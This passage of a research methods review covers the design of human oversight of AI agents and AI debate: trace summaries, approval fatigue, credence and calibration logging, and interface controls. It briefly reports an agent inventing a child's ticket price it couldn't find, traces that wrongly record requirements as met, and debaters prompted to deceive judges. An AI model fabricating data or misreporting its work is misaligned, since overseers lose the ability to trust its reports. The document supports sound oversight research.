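An agent's interface usually provides a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, its actions and its reasons for them, often with screenshots. A complete trace can be too long to read, while a summary can leave out the step where the agent went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

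In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once using the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

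Noticing a mistake and correcting it are different skills, so a study should score them separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes detecting an AI system's errors from taking over when it fails.

#### Three kinds of summary

The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. Participants decided whether the agent's result was correct, and could open the full trace.

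| Summary | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on correct results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

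People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. The specification instead directs attention to whether the result meets the user's needs. It also shows choices the agent made for the user, such as assuming that the family didn't live in Washington State and so couldn't get the residents' price.

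These percentages are rough. Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. People also took longest with the specification, partly because they went back to the full trace more often.

#### A checklist that raised confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the ordinary trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the judge to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it and a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found out. Each judge did four tasks with this screen and four with the ordinary trace alone, with about five minutes per task.

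| | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong results that judges caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results that judges rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

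The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages the paper reports. People caught no more errors with the new screen than with the ordinary trace. The new screen's small advantage in accuracy came from two correct results that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. People may have caught errors faster with the new screen, but with so few cases this could be chance. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

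The green ticks may explain some of this confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, that requirement still got a tick. Software that builds checklists the same way would have the same weakness. A safer design might tick a requirement only after an independent check, and otherwise label it as the agent's claim.

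Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the screens that would appear with tasks too long for them to do.

### Supervising an agent while it works

A judge who sees only the finished run can't stop a harmful action. Judges can instead approve the agent's plan, follow its steps as it works, or approve particular actions. There is much less evidence on whether these approaches help people catch errors.

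**Approving a plan.** The user reads the agent's proposed steps and can edit them before it starts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which involving people in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Many important choices also come up only after the agent starts. In the aquarium task, a user reading the plan could not have known that the agent would fail to find a ticket price and make one up.

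**Taking part in each step.** *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, an agent that divides spreadsheet work into separate actions, records its decisions in the cells and lets the user intervene at each action. Sixteen people used both Pista and an ordinary agent. Taking part affected task results and people's understanding of the task, and the paper concludes that good oversight requires such participation rather than better review afterwards. Sixteen people is a small sample for such a strong conclusion. Stepwise control also requires the user's attention throughout the run, whereas several participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to do something else and come back later.

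**Giving permission.** The agent works alone but asks for permission before certain actions, such as making a payment. People may start approving requests automatically once they have seen enough of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, proposes this as a hypothesis for future research. Most of the developers found supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload had fallen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, while trust, time and fatigue affected how closely they watched the agent.

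Both papers recommend asking users for approval less often and making the important requests easier to judge. The software could let low-risk actions proceed, forbid some actions and ask only about the rest. It could also confirm the goal before the agent starts, and let users undo actions so that they don't have to catch every mistake in advance. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest alternatives when the agent asked for approval, not just accept or reject its action.

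Researchers could test the effect of frequent requests fairly easily by giving every participant the same harmful request after 5, 20 or 60 harmless ones. They would measure how many people in each group approved it and how long they spent reading it. They should also include a group that reviews the finished run for the same total time, because otherwise any benefit of interruptions might come from the extra time people spent reviewing.

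### When overseeing becomes a regular job

Most of these experiments last an hour or less. People who review AI output every week may get bored or fall back on old routines, and the layout can contribute to this.

In 2025, Faas and colleagues ran workshops on checking AI grades for 12 experienced graders in four groups. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI, but the pages looked like exams, and the participant went back to grading as before "because of the formatting of the answers."

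Two of the groups responded by designing screens with no accept button for each answer, only a button to finish the whole task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could focus on a subset. These designs were only paper prototypes. Without an accept button for each answer, researchers also need another way to tell which answers a judge has read.

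*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a real oversight task for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five a week. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the course, so the tutors could read only some of them.

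After six weeks, tutors described the work as repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The researchers made six changes in week 9:

| Change | What tutors could do or see | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Tutors valued it and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to other tutors, with a comment | It created a sense of community |
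| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on their own reviews | They liked it but wanted more frequent feedback |
| New instructions for the assistant | See its behaviour change in response to their comments | It made the work seem more meaningful, but happened only once |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | They said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Write to the student | It allowed more direct help, but students couldn't reply |

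Tutors used the new version for only about three weeks. Faas and colleagues collected questionnaires, but eight people are too few for statistical tests. The researchers also studied how the tutors experienced the work, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. More interesting work may keep people attentive for longer, but this study can't confirm it.

If judges use the conversation filter to pick the conversations they find most interesting, their findings won't show how often the AI makes mistakes overall. The software could give each judge a few randomly chosen conversations first, then let them choose the rest.

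Two problems remained after the changes. Tutors still didn't know whether most of their comments mattered. A screen can show a comment's effect only if somebody acts on it, and the assistant's instructions changed only once.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had criticized something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Peer sharing can expose such disagreements, but Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle them. The teaching team has to decide, for example, how much of a solution the assistant may reveal in a hint. Without that decision, a researcher also has no fixed standard for counting the errors the tutors missed.

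## Recording verdicts and interactions, and the open-source platforms that do it

Researchers can calculate accuracy from the judges' final answers alone. To explain the judges' errors, researchers also need to know how sure the judges were, when they changed their minds and what was on their screens at the time. Most of this is easy to record during a session but can't be reconstructed later.

### Choosing a verdict control

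Studies have asked for verdicts in several ways:

| What the judge enters | Study | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A choice, plus a confidence rating from 0 to 100 | Carro and colleagues | The rating isn't a probability |
| A split of probability between the two answers | Michael and colleagues | One overconfident mistake can dominate a logarithmic score |
| A probability between 5% and 95% | Khan and colleagues | Judges can't express near-certainty |
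| Probabilities, plus a separate self-rating of confidence | Recchia and colleagues | Judges have more to fill in |

A judge who has no idea which of two answers is right should give each a probability of 50%. On Carro and colleagues' scale, where 0 means "not at all confident", the same judge might reasonably enter 0. Researchers can use these ratings to compare judges or to see whether a debate made them more confident. But they can't test the ratings by checking whether answers rated 70 are right 70% of the time, because a rating of 70 doesn't mean a 70% probability.

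Limiting the range keeps one mistake from dominating a judge's average. Under the logarithmic rule from the section on fixed turns, giving the correct answer 1% scores −6.6, while giving it 5% scores −4.3. But a judge who is certain and always right can enter only 95%, and so will appear underconfident by five points. Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident in debates, and the limit may explain a little of that. A range of 1% to 99% would be a reasonable compromise.

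If a slider's handle starts at 50%, a judge who clicks past it leaves the same record as one who thought hard and couldn't decide, so the software should make judges touch the slider before continuing. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to score a final entry of exactly 50%. Counting it as half a correct answer is a sensible choice, since a coin toss would score the same on average.

### Catching slips

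Some judges reach the right answer and then click the wrong one. In Khan and colleagues' study, this happened in 3% of the consultancies and 4% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about five of the 161 wrong verdicts. The researchers could identify these slips because the judges' written explanations supported the answer they hadn't clicked.

Slips can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one, as seems to have happened to four judges in Recchia and colleagues' first study. An analysis of only the wrong verdicts would miss these slips.

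A confirmation step should catch most slips. After the judge enters a verdict, the screen could show "You think it is 85% likely that Pashkov wanted scapegoats", with one button to confirm and another to go back. The message should state the answer in full, because "Answer A, 85%" won't help someone who has mixed up the letters. The software should save both the first entry and any correction, so that researchers can count how often judges changed their verdicts at this step.

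### Asking before, during and after

Recording a judge's credence before they get any help shows whether they already knew the answer or leaned towards one. Without it, a high score after a debate may just reflect what the judges already believed. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one, which let them measure changes in both directions.

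Recording a judge's credence after each round shows which speech changed the judge's mind. In the debate about the spy Pashkov, the credences showed that a reply persuaded a judge who had been leaning toward the wrong answer to switch to the right one. The final verdict alone would not have shown this change. Researchers can also use the credences to calculate how much information the judge gained in each round and to identify judges who stopped as soon as they changed sides.

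Asking judges for their credences repeatedly may influence their answers, since people tend to stick with what they have already written down. To test for this, a designer can ask only a random half of the judges for intermediate credences and compare the two groups' final verdicts.

A study can also end with a different question on the same topic. In one of Carro and colleagues' examples, a judge wrongly believes that supersonic aircraft never existed. The judge reads a debate about US policy towards such aircraft in the 1970s, then answers a question about an accident in 2000. If the debate corrected the underlying belief, the judge should also do better on the new question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% in this version. Carro and colleagues count this as a benefit that carried over, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

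Designers must also decide who sees the judges' credences. Michael and colleagues showed them to the debaters, which could tempt a judge to misstate them, while Carro and colleagues kept judges' prior beliefs hidden.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far judges' stated confidence is from their accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

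ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total number. An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how it works:

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 75% | 10 | 2 |
| 80–90% | 20 | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0 |
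| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 4 |

The weighted gaps add up to 7 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.07. Over all 100 verdicts, average confidence (79%) and accuracy (78%) differ by only 1 point because underconfidence in one bin cancels overconfidence in another. ECE avoids this cancellation by using the absolute gap in each bin.

The invented judges resemble the real ones in Michael and colleagues' human debates, who were mostly underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. The real judges' final verdicts had an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.17 for human consultancy, 0.16 for GPT-4 debate and 0.17 for GPT-4 consultancy.

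Judges can get a low ECE without learning anything. If they put 50% on every two-answer question, they will be right about half the time and their ECE will be near zero. When Michael and colleagues included credences from every turn, GPT-4 debates were the best calibrated, apparently because so many credences were between 50% and 60%.

Small samples also raise ECE. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten verdicts at 85% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about nine points between confidence and accuracy. Michael and colleagues had fewer human consultancies than human debates, so chance probably raised the ECE for consultancy a little more than the ECE for debate. Researchers should compare groups of similar size, or draw equal-sized samples from each, and report accuracy alongside ECE.

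### Filtering and combining verdicts by confidence

If judges are right more often when they are more confident, researchers can keep the verdicts judges are sure of and send the rest for further review. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

Accuracy without the filter was 88%, so the dropped verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Out of every 100 verdicts, the filter keeps 61 that are right and 4 that are wrong, and drops 27 that are right and 8 that are wrong. The filter is useful if someone can look at the 35 dropped questions again, but if the study just left them out, reporting 94% as the overall accuracy would be misleading.

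Filtering by confidence raised accuracy much less in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges were right in 84% of human debates and in only 88% of those where they were at least 95% confident. Before relying on a confidence threshold, a designer should test it on separate questions with known answers. AI judges may need stricter testing. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same transcripts as Khan and colleagues' human judges, was consistently overconfident, and its accuracy wasn't high even on its most confident verdicts.

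Confidence ratings also help combine verdicts when several people judge the same question. Suppose one judge gives answer A a 55% chance of being correct, another gives it 60%, and a third gives answer B 95%. A simple majority picks A. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the probabilities and picks B, because A gets 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.20 and B gets 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.80.

Khan and colleagues had four to eight verdicts on each question under each protocol. When they combined these into a vote weighted by confidence, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It isn't clear whether voting mainly cancelled out judges' mistakes or made up for weak speeches by the honest debater. A study could tell these apart by recording which transcript each judge read, then comparing votes on a single transcript with votes spread over several transcripts of the same question.

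Carro and colleagues also got their best human result from weighted voting, where accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A panel uses several times as much judging time as a single judge, so a fair comparison would give the single judge the same total time.

### What to save from a session

An event log is a time-ordered list of everything that happens in a session. The invented example below uses the story of Captain Orrin, who promises to open a gate at dawn if the flood stays below the wall. The judge has to decide whether Orrin broke his promise, and the consultant argues for the wrong answer, that he did.

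| Time | Event | What the software saves | Question it helps answer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Session starts | Judge's code, condition, assigned answer, version of the screen | Did accuracy differ between conditions? |
| 0:00 | Model connects | Exact model version, settings and full prompt | Did every judge face the same model? |
| 0:25 | Judge enters credence | 50% that he broke it | Did the judge already lean one way? |
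| 0:40 | Speech appears | Full text, and when it started and finished appearing | What could the judge have read? |
| 0:40 | Software checks quotes | Both passages, their positions in the story, "exact match" | Did accurate quotations mislead the judge? |
| 1:50 | Judge enters credence | 80% that he broke it | Which speech moved the judge? |
| 2:05 | Judge opens a panel | Text around the second quotation, open for 6 seconds | Did the judge look for missing context? |
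| 2:30 | Judge sends a message | Full text of the question | Which kinds of question get useful replies? |
| 3:10 | Judge resets the chat | Time, and the conversation up to that point | Did later replies depend on earlier ones? |
| 4:45 | Judge gives a verdict | 30% that he broke it, explanation, any correction | Did the entry match what the judge meant? |
| 4:50 | Session ends | Judge pressed the button; the timer didn't run out | Did the judge choose to stop? |

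The log should contain the text that appeared on the screen, even if researchers have the prompt. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, and a company can update a model without changing its name. The software should also add a new line for each event and never overwrite an old one. Otherwise, a judge who goes back a page could replace their first credence with a later one.

Measuring a judge's thinking time from the moment the model finishes writing can overstate it, because the chat window may still be displaying the reply. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) measured delays in Simple Chat, an open-source chat window that researchers can embed in a survey. When replies were streamed, the first characters took a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds to appear, depending on the set-up. Complete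 replies took 12.5 to 16.1 seconds, mostly because the window reveals text at a fixed speed of 20 milliseconds per character. It's better to record when the model replied, when the first words appeared and when the last ones did. Researchers can also turn off the animation by changing the code.

### Tagging errors

Error tagging means labelling each wrong verdict with what went wrong. Khan and colleagues tagged all 161 wrong verdicts in their study by reading the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. A verdict can have several labels, so the percentages for the labels usually add up to more than 100.

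Some labels come straight from the log, while others take a good deal of reading. The percentages here are from the human debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong:

| What went wrong | Share | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Log |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | Judge's messages and explanation |
| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% | Transcript and explanation |
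| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | Transcript |
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | Transcript and full story |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13% | Full story and debaters' feedback |

A designer can fix early stopping by changing the software, but missing evidence calls for a better debater, and no change to the judge's screen will help with a faulty question.

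Faulty questions also limit how accurate judges can be. After each debate, Michael and colleagues used one question on a feedback form to ask debaters to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the official answer was correct. Debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned against it 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that the best accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, which puts the judges' 84% about 8.5 points below the achievable maximum.

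Tagging involves judgment, especially for labels such as "misled by intuition", so two people should tag each session independently and report how often they agree. They should also tag a random sample of correct verdicts to see whether the same problems are as common there.

### What a log can't show

A log records what the software did and what the judge clicked or typed. It can show that a panel was open for six seconds, but not whether the judge was looking at it.

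*HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that places participants in a simulated task with a live AI model and records how long they take to respond and to write each message, what they delete and where they pause. These signals could reveal hesitation that a transcript would not show. But people differ greatly in how fast they type and how they correct errors, and Zhu and colleagues caution that keystrokes alone may be unreliable evidence of effort. Comparing a judge's pauses with the same judge's pauses on other questions should remove some of this variation. Zhu and colleagues had not yet begun collecting data for their example study, so we don't yet know how much the signals add.

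A short question about a speech usually gives clearer evidence of whether judges read it than the time they spent on the page. The answer should be obvious to anyone who read the speech. Such questions will make judges read more carefully, so every group in the study should get them.

Outside help is harder to detect, because a judge can look up an answer or ask another chatbot on a phone without leaving a trace. Deliberate Lab's *Changelog* lists a setting that stops participants from pasting text into the chat, which the developers added to protect against bots. This would make copying from another chatbot more tedious, though people could still retype the text. It would also interfere with studies like Bowman and colleagues', where judges could paste the question into the chat. Asking judges at the end whether they used anything else, and promising that the answer won't affect their pay,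 may reveal more than software can.

### Protecting what judges write

People type unexpected things into a chat window. A judge checking a medical answer may mention their own illness, and a frustrated judge may name an employer. If the software saves deleted text, it also keeps what the judge decided not to send.

Researchers can reduce the risk by separating the conversation from the person's identity. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for live experiments with people and language models that gives each participant a private code to open the session and a public code that appears wherever other participants might see it. The hosted version deletes experiment data after six months to comply with European data-protection law, so researchers need to export their logs before then and delete their downloaded copies after a similar period.

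Bermudez Schettino and colleagues point out that using a university's own servers keeps stored data inside the institution, which can make ethics review simpler, while a commercial host may require a formal data-processing agreement. Unless the researchers run the model themselves, a commercial model provider also receives the judge's messages, wherever the transcripts are stored, and the researchers should disclose this in the consent form.

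Simple Chat identifies participants by a code in the chat's web address, which can be their code from the recruitment site. Using a code made up for the study instead keeps the chat records separate from the recruitment site's records. Anyone with the address can open the chat, so researchers should turn on the access limits, which are off by default.

Before transcripts are published, a person should read the judges' messages and remove personal details, because automatic tools catch email addresses more reliably than indirect clues such as "my sister's clinic in the village".

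### Code from earlier oversight studies

Several of the research groups have put their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software:

| Study | Repository | What a designer might reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | julianmichael/debate | Turn-taking between people, verified quotes, a credence at every turn |
| Khan and colleagues | ucl-dark/llm_debate | AI debates and consultancies with quotation checking |
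| Rahman and colleagues | salman-lui/ai-debate | Debates in front of judges who already hold a view |
| Recchia and colleagues | modulo-research/bias | Probabilities before and after a free chat |
| Carro and colleagues | FAIR-IALAB-UBA/Debate-NeurIPS26 | Beliefs before and after a debate, and votes by several judges |

Michael and colleagues' platform is the most complete starting point for debates between people, with screens for both debaters as well as the judge. Their paper links to a version of the code set aside for the 2023 experiments, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the study exactly. A new study would have to replace the 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models.

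Khan and colleagues' code suits studies where AI models do the arguing. They released it with all 6,476 human judgments, including those from their pilot experiments, so a designer can try out an analysis before recruiting anyone. The researchers also used the judging screen to read transcripts and act as judges, and found this a quick way to notice debaters who repeated quotations, ignored their opponents or gave up.

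Carro and colleagues' repository, from 2026, is the newest and contains the data and code for all their experiments. It's the natural choice for studies with several judges per question.

Research code is often no longer updated after the paper is published. Before building on any of these platforms, a designer should check when the code was last updated, install it on a clean machine and run one full session with a current model. They should also check the licence, because public code doesn't always come with permission to reuse it.

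### General platforms for live experiments

General platforms handle tasks that most studies share, such as consent, random assignment and payment. They differ mainly in how they deal with live models and with several people at once.

| Platform | Live chat with a model | Several people together | What it saves | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate Lab | Built in, with many providers | Yes, with any number of models | Chats, survey answers and a log of calls to models | Open source, with a version hosted by Google |
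| Simple Chat | Built in, with many providers | One person per chat | Transcripts, interaction data and settings | Open source, with a version hosted by a Max Planck institute |
| oTree | Possible since version 6.0, with extra code | Yes | Researchers must save chats with models themselves | Needs programming |
| Empirica | Not designed for it | Yes | Depends on the researcher's code | Open source, needs programming |
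| HARP | Built in | Not its focus | Transcripts and typing behaviour | The paper gives no link to the code |

Researchers should expect to add quotation checking themselves on any of these platforms.

Researchers can assemble an experiment on Deliberate Lab from ready-made stages, such as surveys and chats, without programming. Qian and colleagues report that in the platform's first year, 88 researchers created 597 experiments on it, with 9,195 participant entries. One AI safety researcher planned to use it for 1,000 debates between a person and a model to measure how persuasive the model was. A psychology student who ran a study with 1,000 people estimated that building it elsewhere would have taken at least two or three months.

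The platform would still need some adjustment for a debate study. Its models can choose whether to respond to a message, and a setting imitates human typing speed. These features make a group chat feel natural, but judges in a debate should see speeches in a fixed order, or both at once. Developers can write a custom stage for this, as an economics student did for a bargaining game. Researchers can also change a model's prompt during a session, which is useful in a pilot but risky in the main study, where the prompt should stay the same after the first judge starts.

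According to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, Deliberate Lab had an Apache 2.0 licence in July 2025, which lets others use and change the code. In May 2026, the newest entry in its changelog was from October 2025, so any later changes would have to be found in the code itself. Deliberate Lab also offers office hours and an email address for questions, which may matter more to a small team than how often the code changes. Deliberation Lab, despite its similar name, is a separate project that runs live sessions for small groups. Its *Readers and Reviewers* explains that a readable file specifies the whole experiment, which makes the experiment easier for others to check or repeat.

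Simple Chat does less, which makes it easier to fit into an existing study. It works inside survey tools such as Qualtrics, and the chat looks the same in each. Researchers can set a different prompt for each participant, which is enough to assign a consultant to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They can also request a single reply, such as a debater's speech, without opening a chat.

oTree, a long-established tool for economic games, gained a way to contact models in version 6.0. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues warn that researchers must build the chat screen themselves, and that replies could arrive in an unexpected order and cause errors. Two add-ons, oTree GPT and SCALE, do some of this work but support only OpenAI's models.

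### Adapting or building

Many oversight studies don't need a special platform. If judges read finished transcripts, researchers can generate the debates and check the quotations in advance, then put the debates into an ordinary survey. The survey should show one round per page so that it can record the judge's credence after each round.

For a free-form chat with one model, embedding Simple Chat in a survey is probably the quickest option. Deliberate Lab makes more sense when several people must be online together or when judges talk to several models. To repeat or extend a published debate study, it's best to start from that study's own code, since small differences in the interface could change the result.

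Building a new interface is worth the effort when the study tests the display itself. Panels that show a quotation's context, speeches that stay hidden until both are ready, and a checklist linked to an agent's screenshots are hard to add to a general tool. Even then, a designer can use existing software for recruitment, consent and payment, and build only the judging screen.

Whichever route they choose, the researchers should run a few sessions among themselves before the first paid judge logs in, and give the exported log to a colleague who wasn't there. The colleague should be able to work out from the log what each judge saw and did, and recalculate the accuracy and calibration error.

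## Testing whether a result depends on the interface

A study may favour one oversight method over another only because of the screen it used. To find out, researchers can test both methods on two screens and check whether the better method stays the same. These invented scores show three possible results for debate and consultancy:

| | Screen 1: debate, consultancy | Screen 2: debate, consultancy | Debate's lead |
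|---|---|---|---|
| The screen helps both equally | 84%, 74% | 90%, 80% | Stays at 10 points |
| The lead shrinks | 84%, 74% | 86%, 84% | Falls to 2 points |
| The order reverses | 84%, 74% | 78%, 82% | Becomes a 4-point deficit |

Statisticians call a change in the lead an interaction. The first row has none, so debate's lead doesn't depend on which of these screens people use. With the results in the last row, a researcher who had tested only screen 1 would recommend the wrong method for people using screen 2.

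### Four debate studies on the same stories

Debate on QuALITY stories is a good case for studying interface effects, because research groups have tested it in different ways and got different results.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers. The workers did the task with three displays. The first showed only the story, the second added short extracts that paid writers had chosen to support each answer, and the third added both the extracts and the writers' arguments.

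Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the extracts. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

Workers may not have paid much attention to the arguments. They took a median of 57 seconds with the arguments on the screen and 54 seconds without, so they must have either skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, at least after being misled a few times.

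The two arguments also didn't respond to each other, so the researchers had writers add counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, but debate still didn't help them answer the questions.

Later studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found that it did, though not in every version. The four studies differed in many ways:

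| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | Paid writers | Paid writers | Mostly student debaters, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts |
| Turns | One argument each | An argument and a counter-argument | Until the judge stopped | Three rounds |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
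| Quotations | Extracts linked to the story | Extracts beside each argument | Verified quotes | Quotes marked verified or unverified |
| Judges' questions | No | No | Yes | Tested with and without |
| Judges | Workers who passed a reading test | The best 16 of 32 in a pilot | People who also debated | 21 of 30 people, after a week of training |
| Debate compared with | Extracts without arguments | Extracts without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
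| Result | No benefit | No benefit | 84% against 74% with people, 78% against 80% with GPT-4 | 88% against 78% |

### Why no single change gets the credit

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones hadn't. Debaters always had to expect another round, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story themselves.

Khan and colleagues' results make it less likely that the first two conditions are necessary. Their debates always ended after three rounds, and debate beat consultancy whether or not judges could ask questions.

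The judge's access to the story looks more important. Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which an AI judge had the same information and ability as the debaters. On nine of ten sets of questions, the judge did worse than it could without a debate. But the judges were AIs working on other tasks, so the result doesn't settle what happened with people in the earlier studies.

The studies also measured different things, so their results could both be right. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the extracts, while the later studies tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one. Neither later study had a group that saw the quotations without the arguments, so much of the help people got there may also have come from the quotations. Researchers could test this by removing the debaters' own words from half the transcripts and leaving the quotations.

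Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were people but not when they were GPT-4. This contrast could be chance (p ≈ 0.15), so it may not reflect the debaters' skill. The study had only 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to about 10 in favour of debate.

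Khan and colleagues' first experiment with human judges also used the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, without picking the most persuasive drafts. Judges still got at least 86% of the static debates right, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. So the choice of GPT-4 as debater can't explain the difference between the two studies. The studies also differed in their prompts, questions, judges and stopping rule.

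### Controls for a fair comparison

#### Equal words and quotations

People can favour an answer just because there is more text supporting it. In the single-turn study, every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and every extra extract added 4.2 points. An argument 50 words longer than its rival would therefore gain about six points, whether or not its answer was right.

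A protocol with two speakers also produces more text than one with a single speaker, unless the single speaker has a higher length limit. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round and a consultant 300. Michael and colleagues had earlier done much the same with character limits.

Equal limits per round don't guarantee that judges read equal amounts, especially if they decide when to stop. Based on Michael and colleagues' averages, a human debate contained about 3,600 characters of argument and a human consultancy about 4,000. Because the consultancies were longer, extra text can't explain why debate did better. Researchers should report both the limits and how much text judges saw.

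#### Swapped positions

Each answer should appear first about half the time. Khan and colleagues showed AI judges every debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time. They could reuse the same speeches because the debaters' prompts never mentioned "A" or "B", so the debaters didn't either.

This doesn't work for interactive debates, because people write things like "Debater A, where is your evidence?" The researchers instead randomized the order for human judges. Position had little effect on judges who read a transcript but more on people who saw only the question and answers, so the comparison group without help needs this control at least as much as the others.

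#### Identical prompts for both sides

When Khan and colleagues gave the debater with the wrong answer tips on deception, accuracy rose, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. Judges can score 100% if the wrong side always gives up, but that score doesn't measure how well they would do against a debater that tries to win.

Small changes in a prompt can have the same effect. When the researchers reworded part of their consultant prompt, concessions affected an extra 3% of all questions. A study comparing two screens should therefore use the same prompts with both, count the concessions, and report the results with and without the sessions where they occurred.

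Giving the debaters different prompts can also cause small differences in style that reveal which side is lying. In real oversight, nobody would know which debater should get the deceptive prompt.

#### Keeping the screen the same

Another control is to change the method without changing anything the judge sees. In double consultancy, two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. A debate with only one turn looks the same to the judge, because neither debater can reply.

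*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained for debate with models trained for consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent. Language-model judges were about equally accurate with both at the start of training, but later reached more accurate verdicts with the debate models. Neither format changed during training, so the later difference must come from what the models had learned to write.

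In this study, judges were also equally accurate with one turn and two. If this holds for people, the lack of a reply may not explain the weak results of the single-turn debates that Parrish and colleagues tested. Their writers did have a reason to be persuasive, since they earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

### Debate's lead across eight experiments

Khan and colleagues spent five weeks adjusting their set-up before the main test. They ran seven smaller experiments with human judges, each on new questions:

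| Experiment | Questions | Judgments | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 567 | GPT-4 without any selection of drafts |
| 2 | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 4 drafts |
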